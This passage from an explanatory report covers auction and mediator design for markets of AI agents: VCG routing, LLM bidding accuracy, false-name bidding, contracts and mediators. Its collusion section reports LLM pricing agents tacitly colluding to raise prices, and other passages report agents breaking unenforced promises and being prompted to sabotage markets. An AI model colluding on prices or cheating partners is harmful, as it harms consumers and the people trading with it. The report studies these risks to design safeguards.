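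Bidder 1 can't gain by lying, because its report doesn't affect the price it would pay for either slot. Bidder 2's values set those prices at 8 − 7 = 1 for slot a and 8 − 8 = 0 for slot b. Bidder 1 would gain 10 − 1 = 9 from slot a and 6 from slot b, and it gets slot a if it reports honestly. It would still get slot a at the same price if it claimed the slot was worth 100, but if it claimed only 6.50, it would get slot b and gain 6.

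The same argument works for any number of bidders and items. Write vᵢ(x) for bidder i's true value of an assignment x, and R(x) for the total value that the others report for it. Bidder i's gain after paying is

vᵢ(x) + R(x) − (the highest R possible without i).

Agent i's report cannot change the last term. The platform chooses x to maximise i's reported value plus R(x), so an honest report makes the platform maximise i's own gain. With only one item, VCG is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

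### IEMAS: auctioning places on language models

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses VCG to decide which language model answers each request. The bidders are clients, which may be AI agents partway through a longer job. Independent providers run the models on their own servers, each of which can handle only a limited number of requests at once. A hub between the clients and providers runs the auction.

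Much of the possible saving comes from reusing earlier work. To answer the tenth message of a conversation, a model needs to process the previous nine, unless its server still has the results of that processing in its KV cache. If the tenth message goes to a different server, that server has to process the earlier messages again.

The hub collects requests for a few milliseconds so that it can compare them. For each request and each server, it estimates how much of the text the server has already processed:

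overlap = length of the opening text shared with the conversation's last prompt on that server / length of the new prompt.

A small prediction program for each server combines the overlap with other facts, such as how busy the server is, and forecasts the cost, quality and delay of an answer. The value of a match to the client is

v = δ × quality − (1 − δ) × delay,

where δ, between 0 and 1, shows how much the client cares about quality relative to speed. The hub subtracts the forecast cost and discards any match that would cost more than it is worth. From the rest, it picks the set with the highest total without overloading any server. It uses an algorithm that finds the exact optimum, which matters because honesty may stop being the best strategy if the platform only approximates the best assignment. After each answer, the hub compares its forecast with what happened and updates the program.

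Each client pays the cost of its own answer plus the loss it causes other clients, so the hub never pays providers more than it collects. If slots a and b were servers and the values were already net of running costs, bidder 1 would pay the cost of its answer plus 1.

To calculate the payments, the hub has to solve the problem once with all the requests and once more without each request, so a batch of 16 requests takes 17 runs. Liu and colleagues limit the computation by dividing the servers among several hubs with different specialities. In a simulation with 100 servers and 200 requests, using more hubs cut computing time sharply and reduced welfare only a little.

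The researchers report that IEMAS lowered average cost by 35 percent and latency, the delay before an answer, by up to 2.9 times. They tested it with small Llama and Qwen models on three sets of questions. The table compares it with the best of five other routing methods on each measure.

| Questions | IEMAS cost | Lowest rival cost | IEMAS delay | Shortest rival delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 355 ms | 342 ms |
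| QuAC (long contexts) | 15.9 | 15.4 | 162 ms | 189 ms |
| HotpotQA (reasoning) | 28.7 | 34.2 | 284 ms | 372 ms |

The 35 percent saving comes from a comparison with MFRouter on CoQA, but MFRouter was not the cheapest rival. Compared with the cheapest, IEMAS saved 27 percent. The 2.9 figure matches a comparison with one of the slower methods on QuAC, where choosing servers at random was only 17 percent slower than IEMAS. The delays were measured only until the first piece of the answer arrived.

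IEMAS sent conversations to a server that had already processed them far more often than the other methods did. On CoQA, it reused 80 percent of the stored work, compared with 53 percent for the next best method. A hub that made the same forecasts but charged nobody would have saved just as much work, because the payments don't affect who gets which server as long as everyone is honest.

**The evidence that agents do best by bidding truthfully is almost entirely theoretical.** In the efficiency tests, the hub calculated the clients' values from its own forecasts, so the clients had no chance to misreport them. A separate simulation ran 100 auction rounds with four scripted bidders. One bid honestly, one always bid too high, one always bid too low and one bid at random. The honest bidder earned the most, as the theorem predicts. No language model chose bids or tried to find a false bid that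 would earn more.

The theorem also covers only clients. Liu and colleagues assume that providers are honest about costs, because the hub can calculate these from the number of tokens processed. But the hub gets the token counts from the providers' serving software, so a dishonest provider could claim that it reprocessed a whole conversation when most of it was in the cache. The proof considers one batch at a time, but a client in a long conversation might overbid for a server now because staying there will make later answers faster.

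### Agent Exchange: providers bid for the work

*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction in which the providers bid. It is modelled on online advertising, where software bids to show an advert while the page loads. In the paper's example, a user has $3,000 for an urgent business trip to Beijing. The exchange sends the request to several teams of agents, called "hubs", and each proposes a complete trip with a price and an estimated chance of success.

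The exchange scores proposals on price, quality, time and risk, and the best score wins. A second stage divides the work among agents inside the winning team. Either stage can use an auction, but if too few bidders qualify, the exchange assigns the work directly at a standard price based on past transactions.

The winner's payment is "the second-highest composite score plus a small increment", which should encourage truthful bids. But the proposal doesn't explain how to convert a score into money or prove that honesty is the best strategy. A team could also exaggerate its chance of success. A payment rule alone can't show whether a team is any good, so Yang and colleagues would check such claims with benchmark tests, reviews from other agents and past results.

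Their simulation assumes that everyone reports honestly, so it doesn't test any of this. It used profiles of ten real software tools and ran 1,350 trials with five ways of assigning tasks. The auction achieved an average quality of 0.934, compared with 0.929 for random assignment and 0.938 or 0.939 for the other three methods. The paper calls the auction's lead over random assignment significant and moderately large, but the gap of 0.005 is less than a tenth of the standard deviation it reports. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Agent Exchange* claims that competitive selection at several levels gave better results than direct assignment.

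Providers know their own costs and abilities best, but neither IEMAS nor Agent Exchange has been tested with providers that try to profit from that knowledge.

### Whether language models bid truthfully

Several experiments have put language models in second-price auctions, where an agent should bid what the item is worth to its user. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, gave three bidders values of 40, 65 and 90 and ran the auction 30 times with each of two models. The winning bid was exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

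The right bidder won every auction with both models. This is a weak test of efficiency, because the top bidder could bid almost 25 below its true value and still beat an honest bid of 65. Against a rival bidding 88, many of Llama 3.1 8B's errors could have lost the auction. The result does show that a platform can't tell whether its bidders are honest just by checking that the right one wins.

Zhu and colleagues drew new values between $0 and $49 for each auction. They also tested an ascending clock auction, where the price rises in steps of 50 cents and bidders decide at each step whether to stay. The last bidder left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out, so truthful bidders get the same result as in a sealed second-price auction, apart from rounding. The table shows how far, on average, bids were from the true value.

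| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

In a second-price auction, an agent that bids below its value doesn't pay any less if it wins, but it may lose the item. An agent that bids 26 for something worth 30 loses to a rival at 28 and gives up a gain of 2. The models often explained that they were bidding below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but GPT-4o bid 82 to 88 percent of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

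People usually make the opposite mistake and bid too high. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 67 percent of human bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value and only 6 percent were below. Of the GPT-4o bids that differed from its value by more than 2 percent, 81 percent were too low. A seller could therefore expect lower prices from such agents than from human bidders under the same rule.

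Newer models do much better. Zhu and colleagues found an average error of 3 cents for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under the standard description. But when they described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. It often wrongly treated the auction as first-price and correctly calculated the best bid for that format, which is two-thirds of the value when there are three bidders. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

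A user's instructions can also do harm. Telling the four older models to be risk-averse raised their average error from $3.20 to $4.71, although a truthful bid in this auction carries no risk of paying more than the item is worth. Explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not how much the bidder pays, lowered the error to $1.95.

An agent may fail to complete the ascending clock's step-by-step procedure. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini bid almost perfectly in sealed auctions, but with the clock it described the right strategy without carrying it out, so no bids were recorded. A platform could let such an agent submit its limit once and have ordinary software stay in the auction until the price reaches that limit.

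All these auctions were for a single item. VCG with several items is harder for a model, which must value each item and work out why the argument for bidding truthfully still holds.

### One buyer and one seller

IEMAS treats the providers' costs as known, which avoids a deeper problem. When buyers' values and providers' costs are both private, a VCG auction can lose money. Suppose a buyer's agent values a job at 100, the only provider's agent can do it for 60, and neither knows the other's number. VCG charges the buyer the provider's cost of 60 and pays the provider the buyer's value of 100. Neither agent can gain by lying, but the platform loses 40, which equals the entire gain from the deal.

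The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no other rule can avoid this shortfall when neither side knows in advance whether a deal is worthwhile. A rule that makes honesty an equilibrium and ensures that every worthwhile deal happens has to leave each side, on average, at least as much as VCG does. VCG gives each side the whole gain from the deal, which adds up to twice the gain. Someone outside the deal has to supply the difference, or one side would do better to stay away.

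The loss without a subsidy can be moderate. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A fixed price of 50 gives neither side a reason to lie, but it captures only 75 percent of the possible gains because it misses deals where both numbers are above 50 or both are below it. If the two sides submit sealed offers and split the difference, both exaggerate. In one equilibrium, they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, which still captures 84 percent of the gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can do better in this case without a subsidy. Better bargaining agents wouldn't reduce the loss, because it comes from each side's private information.

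More traders make the problem easier. In 1992, the economist Preston McAfee showed that a platform can cancel the worthwhile trade with the smallest gain and use that pair's bids as the prices for everyone else. Traders then do best by bidding honestly, and the platform needs no subsidy. But with only one buyer and one seller, the rule cancels the only possible trade.

### Bidding under several names

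VCG's guarantee assumes that each bidder has one identity. Suppose Carla's agent values slots a and b at 10 together but has no use for either alone, while Dan's agent values each slot at 3. If both agents bid truthfully, Carla gets both slots and pays 6, the amount they would have been worth to Dan.

Dan's agent could instead register as two bidders, one claiming that slot a is worth 10 and the other claiming the same for slot b. These bids add up to 20, so the platform gives each false bidder its slot. If the first false bidder were absent, the other bidders could get a total value of at most 10. They still get 10 when it is present, so it pays nothing. The second pays nothing for the same reason. Dan gets both slots for free, even though he values them at 6 and Carla values them at 10.

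This trick works only because Carla needs both slots. In IEMAS, each request needs only one server, so the trick isn't possible there. But a client who needs both a translator and a fact-checker, and gains nothing from just one, is in Carla's position.

A provider could also use false names to exploit Agent Exchange's switch between auctions and direct assignment. If it had no competitors, it could register a few extra teams and have them submit expensive proposals to trigger an auction. It would win, and its own fake bids would set its payment, up to any limit the user had given. Creating another agent costs almost nothing, so a platform needs to know which person or firm is behind each bidder. A deposit would help only if it exceeded the profit from cheating.

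### Collusion

Two real bidders who would both lose if everyone were honest can agree to bid as Dan's false bidders did. A second-price rule also makes some agreements easy to keep. In the example of the three tenants who valued a flat at 1,500, 1,400 and 1,000, the second agreed to bid only 900. She can't profit from breaking her promise, because the first tenant is still bidding 1,500, which is more than the flat is worth to her. If winners paid their own bids, the first tenant would bid just over 1,000 to benefit from the agreement, and the second could then outbid the first and win the flat.

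The most detailed recent evidence of collusion between language models comes from a pricing game rather than an auction. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers set prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds. Each seller saw everyone's recent prices and was told to maximise its long-run profit. The sellers couldn't communicate, and their instructions mentioned neither coordination nor undercutting. Each product cost 1.00 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of 1.33, while sellers acting together as a monopoly would have charged 2.05.

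At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.20 per round. One that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 in that round and reduces the others to 0.08 each, so high prices are tempting to undercut. Lee measured collusion as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In markets where all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 79 percent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 percent and DeepSeek's Flash model 24 percent. Sellers using GPT-5 nano gained nothing from high prices, because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers. High prices are therefore not always a sign of collusion.

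Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations of models. On average, mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion, although markets with one seller of each model were less collusive than those with four copies of the same model. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price, and the others charged a few cents less. After prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Although Gemini did the most to raise prices, it earned its user less profit than Claude or DeepSeek earned theirs.

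These were the cheapest models from each company, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Earlier work gives some reason to think the cause is more than poor pricing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which agents followed their rivals' prices up and down and seemed to avoid price cuts partly because rivals might retaliate. Small changes in the prompt greatly affected prices. A finding of collusion under competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, which would be hard to find when the agents never exchange messages.

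*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies a market closer to those in this section, the continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers keep posting offers and can trade at any time. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight by a regulator could reduce collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure sometimes kept prices high anyway. An auction platform therefore has good reason to stop bidders from messaging each other and to avoid publishing individual bids, although Lee's sellers needed only past prices to collude.

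The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level and almost down to cost. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Even if such an instruction works, sellers who profit from high prices have little reason to give it to their own agents.

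## Mediators and enforceable agreements between trading agents

A matching rule or an auction settles who trades with whom, but either side may still fail to deliver. Suppose a bakery's agent and a café's agent agree to swap bread for coffee beans, and each firm must decide whether to send its goods before it knows whether the other has. If both deliver, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one delivers, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Whatever the café does, the bakery is better off keeping its bread, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the café delivers and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. The café is in the same position, so neither delivers and each gains 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

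A mediator can solve the problem without forcing anyone to use it. It acts only for those who delegate to it, unlike one agent shared by all users, and it follows a rule announced in advance. In this example, it delivers both firms' goods if both delegate, but if only one does, it holds that firm's goods back. The table shows what the bakery gets.

| Bakery's choice | Café delivers | Café keeps its beans | Café delegates |
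|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the bread | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

For either firm, delegating is never worse than acting alone, and it is better if the other firm delegates too, so both can delegate and get 3 each. This requires the mediator to threaten to hold goods back. If the mediator delivered for any firm that delegated, the café could stay out and get 5.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of mediators in the 2000s. Their mediator has a plan for every group of agents that might delegate to it, and agents can send it messages. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses the simplest kind, where the only message an agent can send is a request for the mediator to act for it. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that this simple kind can support any equilibrium that a mediator can support. They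 also showed that in symmetric games, where everyone faces the same choices and payoffs, some mediator can always achieve the highest possible total payoff with everyone willing to delegate.

One weakness is that a firm gains nothing by delegating alone. If each firm expects the other not to delegate, both may stay out and get a payoff of 1 each.

### Contracts and repeated trade

A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose the firms agree that if only one delivers, the other pays it 3. Cheating a firm that delivers now brings 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from delivering. Delivering to a firm that cheats brings 0 + 3 = 3, which is more than the 1 from cheating back. Once both have signed, each firm does best by delivering, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 would have the same effect. But someone has to establish who delivered and collect the money.

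Repeated trade can also keep selfish agents honest. Suppose each firm delivers until the other cheats and never delivers again after that. If δ is the probability that each trade is followed by another, delivering is at least as good as cheating when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least one half.

### A barter market under eight sets of rules

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared a mediator with seven other arrangements in a simulated market. The 18 traders all ran on DeepSeek-V3. Six could make good A, six good B and six good C. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to traders that could not make it, but nothing to those that could. A trader that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other two goods therefore gained 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. Unused stocks shrank by a fifth each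 round, which discouraged hoarding.

Each trader could deal only with seven to nine neighbours. It could send them private messages and post public ones to the whole market. It could accept an offer, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and sending nothing back. It also saw how often each past partner had cheated. Ng and Shen told every trader that it owed the others no loyalty and should maximise its own total.

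Each market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the researchers added four simple programs that always cheated. They added four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, so cheats made up 47 percent of the traders at the end. The table shows the average gain per honest trader.

| Rule | How it worked | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Handles trades that traders delegate to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
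| Changing partners | Traders can drop neighbours and ask for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software warns, fines and suspends traders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No added rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A trader that breaks a signed contract pays the other 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays 1 to complain, and a guilty trader pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
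| Sanctions | A trader can pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Each trader proposed what the mediator should do when both sides of a trade delegated to it, and what it should do when only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade as offered, split the difference between unequal quantities, or cancel. The traders then voted on the proposals, approving as many as they liked, and the winning design applied to the whole run. After that, each side decided trade by trade whether to delegate, and neither could cheat if both did.

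Ng and Shen do not report which of the nine possible designs won. Their prompt gave traders an example design that carried out the trade if both sides delegated and cancelled it if only one did. This is essentially the same as the bakery and café's mediator, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether DeepSeek-V3 could have invented it.

The mediator raised gains 29 percent above those in the market with messages only, but four of the seven added rules did worse than having none. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for sanctions to free-riding, since each trader would rather someone else paid to punish cheats. Free-riding cannot be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as the one with messages only, yet its gains were 41 percent lower even before the cheats arrived. Traders may have punished each other too much,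 or the threat of punishment may have discouraged them from trading.

Traders drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let another 725 expire. They broke 21 percent of the 3,330 that came due. The penalty was 6 regardless of the deal's size, so a trader that withheld more than two units could still come out ahead if it swapped each one for something worth 3.

The reputation rule was slow to identify cheats. After each trade the software calculated

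new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × outcome,

where the outcome was 1 for a completed trade and 0 for a defection. Scores started at 1, so a trader with no history looked perfect and had to cheat seven times in a row to fall below one half.

The exact ranking is uncertain because Ng and Shen ran each market only once. When they later replaced the simple cheats with language models told to sabotage the mediated market, the total ranged from 1,350 to 1,773, depending on the saboteurs' instructions. The first set of saboteurs raised the total by 217, more than the mediator's lead over changing partners.

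### Did the agents cooperate because it paid?

The market with messages only is a control for the added rules. Its traders cooperated enough to do fairly well, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 is inclined to be honest, because they met the same neighbours repeatedly, which gives even a selfish trader a reason to deliver.

In the mediated market, both sides delegated 57.8 percent of trades. No one defected in the rest, where cheating was still possible. Ng and Shen suggest that having the mediator available deterred cheating. Traders may instead have delegated their risky trades and dealt directly with partners they already trusted. The paper does not give the defection rate in the market with messages only, which is needed to tell whether the mediator made anyone more honest. The researchers had also told traders that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection", which may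 have led some to delegate.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, provide a cleaner test. They used one-off social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma, and gave the actions neutral labels so that models would be less likely to recognise the games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. As reported earlier, they averaged only 0.07 without a mechanism, where 1 would mean full cooperation. With the same games and the same instruction to maximise their own points, the averages with a mechanism were:

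- 0.80 with contracts;
- 0.70 with a mediator;
- 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly;
- 0.32 when partners changed but agents could see each partner's past actions;
- 0.23 when they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.

Since only the rule changed, the agents evidently cooperated because of it. Their written reasoning supports this, as a judge model found that they mostly justified their decisions by self-interest and by what other rational players would do. But Tewolde and colleagues had told the agents to be selfish, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would treat a trading partner if a user had just asked them to buy coffee.

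Here, too, the agents proposed mediators and voted on them. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, 80 to 89 percent of the proposals would have made delegating an equilibrium. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B sometimes failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, the main reason contracts scored higher. GPT-4o occasionally recognised that delegating was the best choice and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

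Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned the most. With a mediator or contracts, cooperation rose to almost 100 percent. Without any mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The mechanisms should therefore keep working as users choose more successful agents, at least in games this simple.

The weak results for reputation are harder to explain, because agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. A platform that relies on reviews to keep agents honest would need to test whether the agents use those reviews sensibly.

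Contracts did best in these games but did worse than having no rule in the barter market, probably because the procedures differed. Tewolde and colleagues' agents accepted or rejected one contract, and software then made the payments. Ng and Shen's traders had to negotiate, sign and fulfil a separate contract for each deal, and could pay the penalty instead of delivering.

Models also differ in how well they keep promises that nobody enforces. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured squares and could promise to spend chips on each other's moves. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1 percent of these promises, GPT-4.1 23 percent and Qwen-3-30B 94 percent, though some agents had run out of the right chips. When software enforced an agreed contract, the average joint score across six models rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.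 On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, enforcement raised the score of the player who needed help by 68 percent and hardly changed the other player's score.

Agents' own inclinations will still matter where rules are incomplete. Ng and Shen cite a proof from *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026) that when contracts don't cover every situation, no mechanism can fully close the gap between the outcome of selfish play and the best joint outcome. Agents can close it if they give some weight to the group's welfare.

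No study seems to have tested a mediator whose published rule gives no agent a reason to delegate. If agents delegated to it as often as to a well-designed mediator, they would be following the prompt's advice rather than responding to the rule.

### Mediating the choice of agent

Tennenholtz has since applied the idea to an earlier stage, when people choose which agents to send to a negotiation. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz use "mediator" for anyone who influences that choice. This mediator can ban some models or tools, pay people to choose others, recommend a combination, or decide what information to reveal, but does not carry out trades.

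In one example, two firms each choose between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without a mediator, both choose the cheap model, the second firm adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, but neither firm has a reason to choose a strong model. If the platform acts as mediator and bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and they get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm is slightly worse off.

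A mediator can get agents to coordinate by promising a payment that it never has to make. Suppose two firms' agents can negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both use ordinary language, the firms get 5 and 3. If both use the structured format, they get 3 and 5, and if the agents' choices differ, each firm gets −2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to a firm that chooses ordinary language when the other does not. Choosing ordinary language then gives the first firm 5 instead of −2 if the other does the same, and 6 instead of 3 if it doesn't. The second firm gets 3 instead of −2, or 6 instead of 5. Ordinary language is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays the bonus.

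The mediator could have made the same promise for the structured format, which would have given the second firm the 5. The mediator's choice of format therefore decides which firm gets more. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest tossing a coin to choose the format, then recommending it to both firms. Neither firm gains by ignoring the recommendation, and each gets 4 on average.

They also used bargaining results from 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to calculate what a mediator could achieve when two people each choose a model. Restricting both people to certain Gemini models would raise total welfare by about 11 percent. They had to leave out Gemini 1.5 Flash because including it would have created a second equilibrium that was worse than having no mediator. Recommending pairs of models and rewarding people with vouchers would raise welfare by about 30 percent, though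 the vouchers would cost about a third of the gain. These predictions assume rational users, and nobody has tested them on people choosing real agents.

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can do harm by discouraging experiments or by taking an advantage away from someone who was doing well without it. They suggest requiring that mediation leave no participant worse off, and considering the interests of outsiders, such as model developers, when the mediator's choices affect them. The Gemini restriction shows why outsiders matter, because a platform that sold those models would profit from the restriction whether or not its customers did.

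### Who runs the mediator

The bakery and the café have to trust their mediator to follow its published rule and to report correctly who delegated. The mediator also has to control the goods. In the barter market, the mediator was the simulation's own software, so it could not steal, make mistakes or go bankrupt. A real mediator would probably be a marketplace or a payment company that holds money until both sides have delivered. If it earns a commission on completed trades, it has a reason to carry out trades that it should cancel. It may also be unable to judge quality. The simulated goods were identical units, but a mediator delivering a second-hand bicycle may not know that its brakes don't work.

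The freedom to stay out gives surprisingly little protection against a biased mediator. Suppose that when both firms delegate, the mediator always sends the bakery's bread but holds back the café's beans with probability q. On average the bakery gets 3(1 − q) and the café gets 3 + 2q. Acting alone would bring the bakery only 1, so it still does best to delegate as long as

3(1 − q) ≥ 1,

or q is no more than two thirds. The mediator could cheat the bakery in well over half of its deals without losing it as a customer.

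Ivanov and colleagues met the opposite problem when they trained mediators by trial and error. Some agents refused to delegate to a mediator that aimed only to maximise the total, either because its aims differed from theirs or because they could exploit those who did delegate. They solved this by adding constraints that gave agents a reason to delegate. But the bakery calculation shows that a mediator users are willing to accept may still be far from fair. Users would be better protected if they could switch to a rival, or if outsiders could check the mediator's records against the published rule.

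Agreements in ordinary language require trust in whoever interprets them. Before each move in the board game, a judge model read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached their goals in 46 percent of games with these agreements, compared with 61 percent with no contract and 79 percent with a contract turned into code. The judge was highly accurate, and the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but agents with an agreement in ordinary language relied on it too much and made fewer of the extra trades they needed. The judge, Qwen-3-235B, was also one of the six models playing. This favoured neither side, because each model played a copy of itself, but a real trader might object if the judge and the other side's agent were the same model.

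It is safer to let the neutral party propose terms that bind only if both sides accept them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes one such mediator, a confidential language model that talks to both parties and suggests a replacement for their deal. Many users may prefer to keep that control. The paper cites a study of more than 200 people, who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that negotiated for them, although they got better results from the AI negotiator.

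People outside these agreements also need protection. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion, for example if sellers delegated their pricing to a mediator that kept prices high.

### Changing the parts of an institution

Ng and Shen compared one version each of familiar institutions, such as courts and contracts. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that designers should treat such institutions as combinations of parts that they can vary separately. The parts include who takes part, who owes what to whom, who learns what and when, which records persist, and how payments are settled. Similar institutions often differ in only one or two of these parts. For example, a sealed-bid auction and an open-outcry auction can use the same rule for choosing the winner but differ in what bidders know.

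Human institutions tie some parts together because people cannot be copied. A plumber's skill, duty to finish the job and right to payment all belong to one person. With software they can come apart, and Gurney and Morstatter simulated three ways to treat a copy of an agent that plans delivery routes:

- The copy becomes a new supplier, which owns its skill, owes the work and receives the payment.
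- The original's owner licenses the skill to a temporary worker, which does the job and disappears, and the owner receives the payment.
- The copy becomes a successor that shares the original's duties but not its bank balance. Whichever of them does the job receives the payment and settles the duty for both.

All three versions completed the same 64 tasks, along the same routes and in the same time, but the first and third ended with 40 economic participants and the second with 24. Someone who looked only at the work could not have told who owned the copy or who was accountable for it.

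That question matters when a copy fails to deliver. Under the first arrangement, a cheating agent could copy itself and start again with a clean record, which meant a perfect score in Ng and Shen's reputation system. Under the third, the copy would still share the original's duties, but the designer would have to decide whether it also inherited the bad record. Gurney and Morstatter's simulation cannot show which arrangement works best, because every task succeeded and the agents could not cheat.

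The barter market would be a good place to test this. Researchers could let cheats copy themselves and compare the results when copies inherit the original's record with the results when they don't. They could also set the contract penalty in proportion to the size of the deal, or vary how long a decision to delegate lasts. Ivanov and colleagues have already varied the length of delegation with their trained agents, and found that longer commitments gave the mediator more power.
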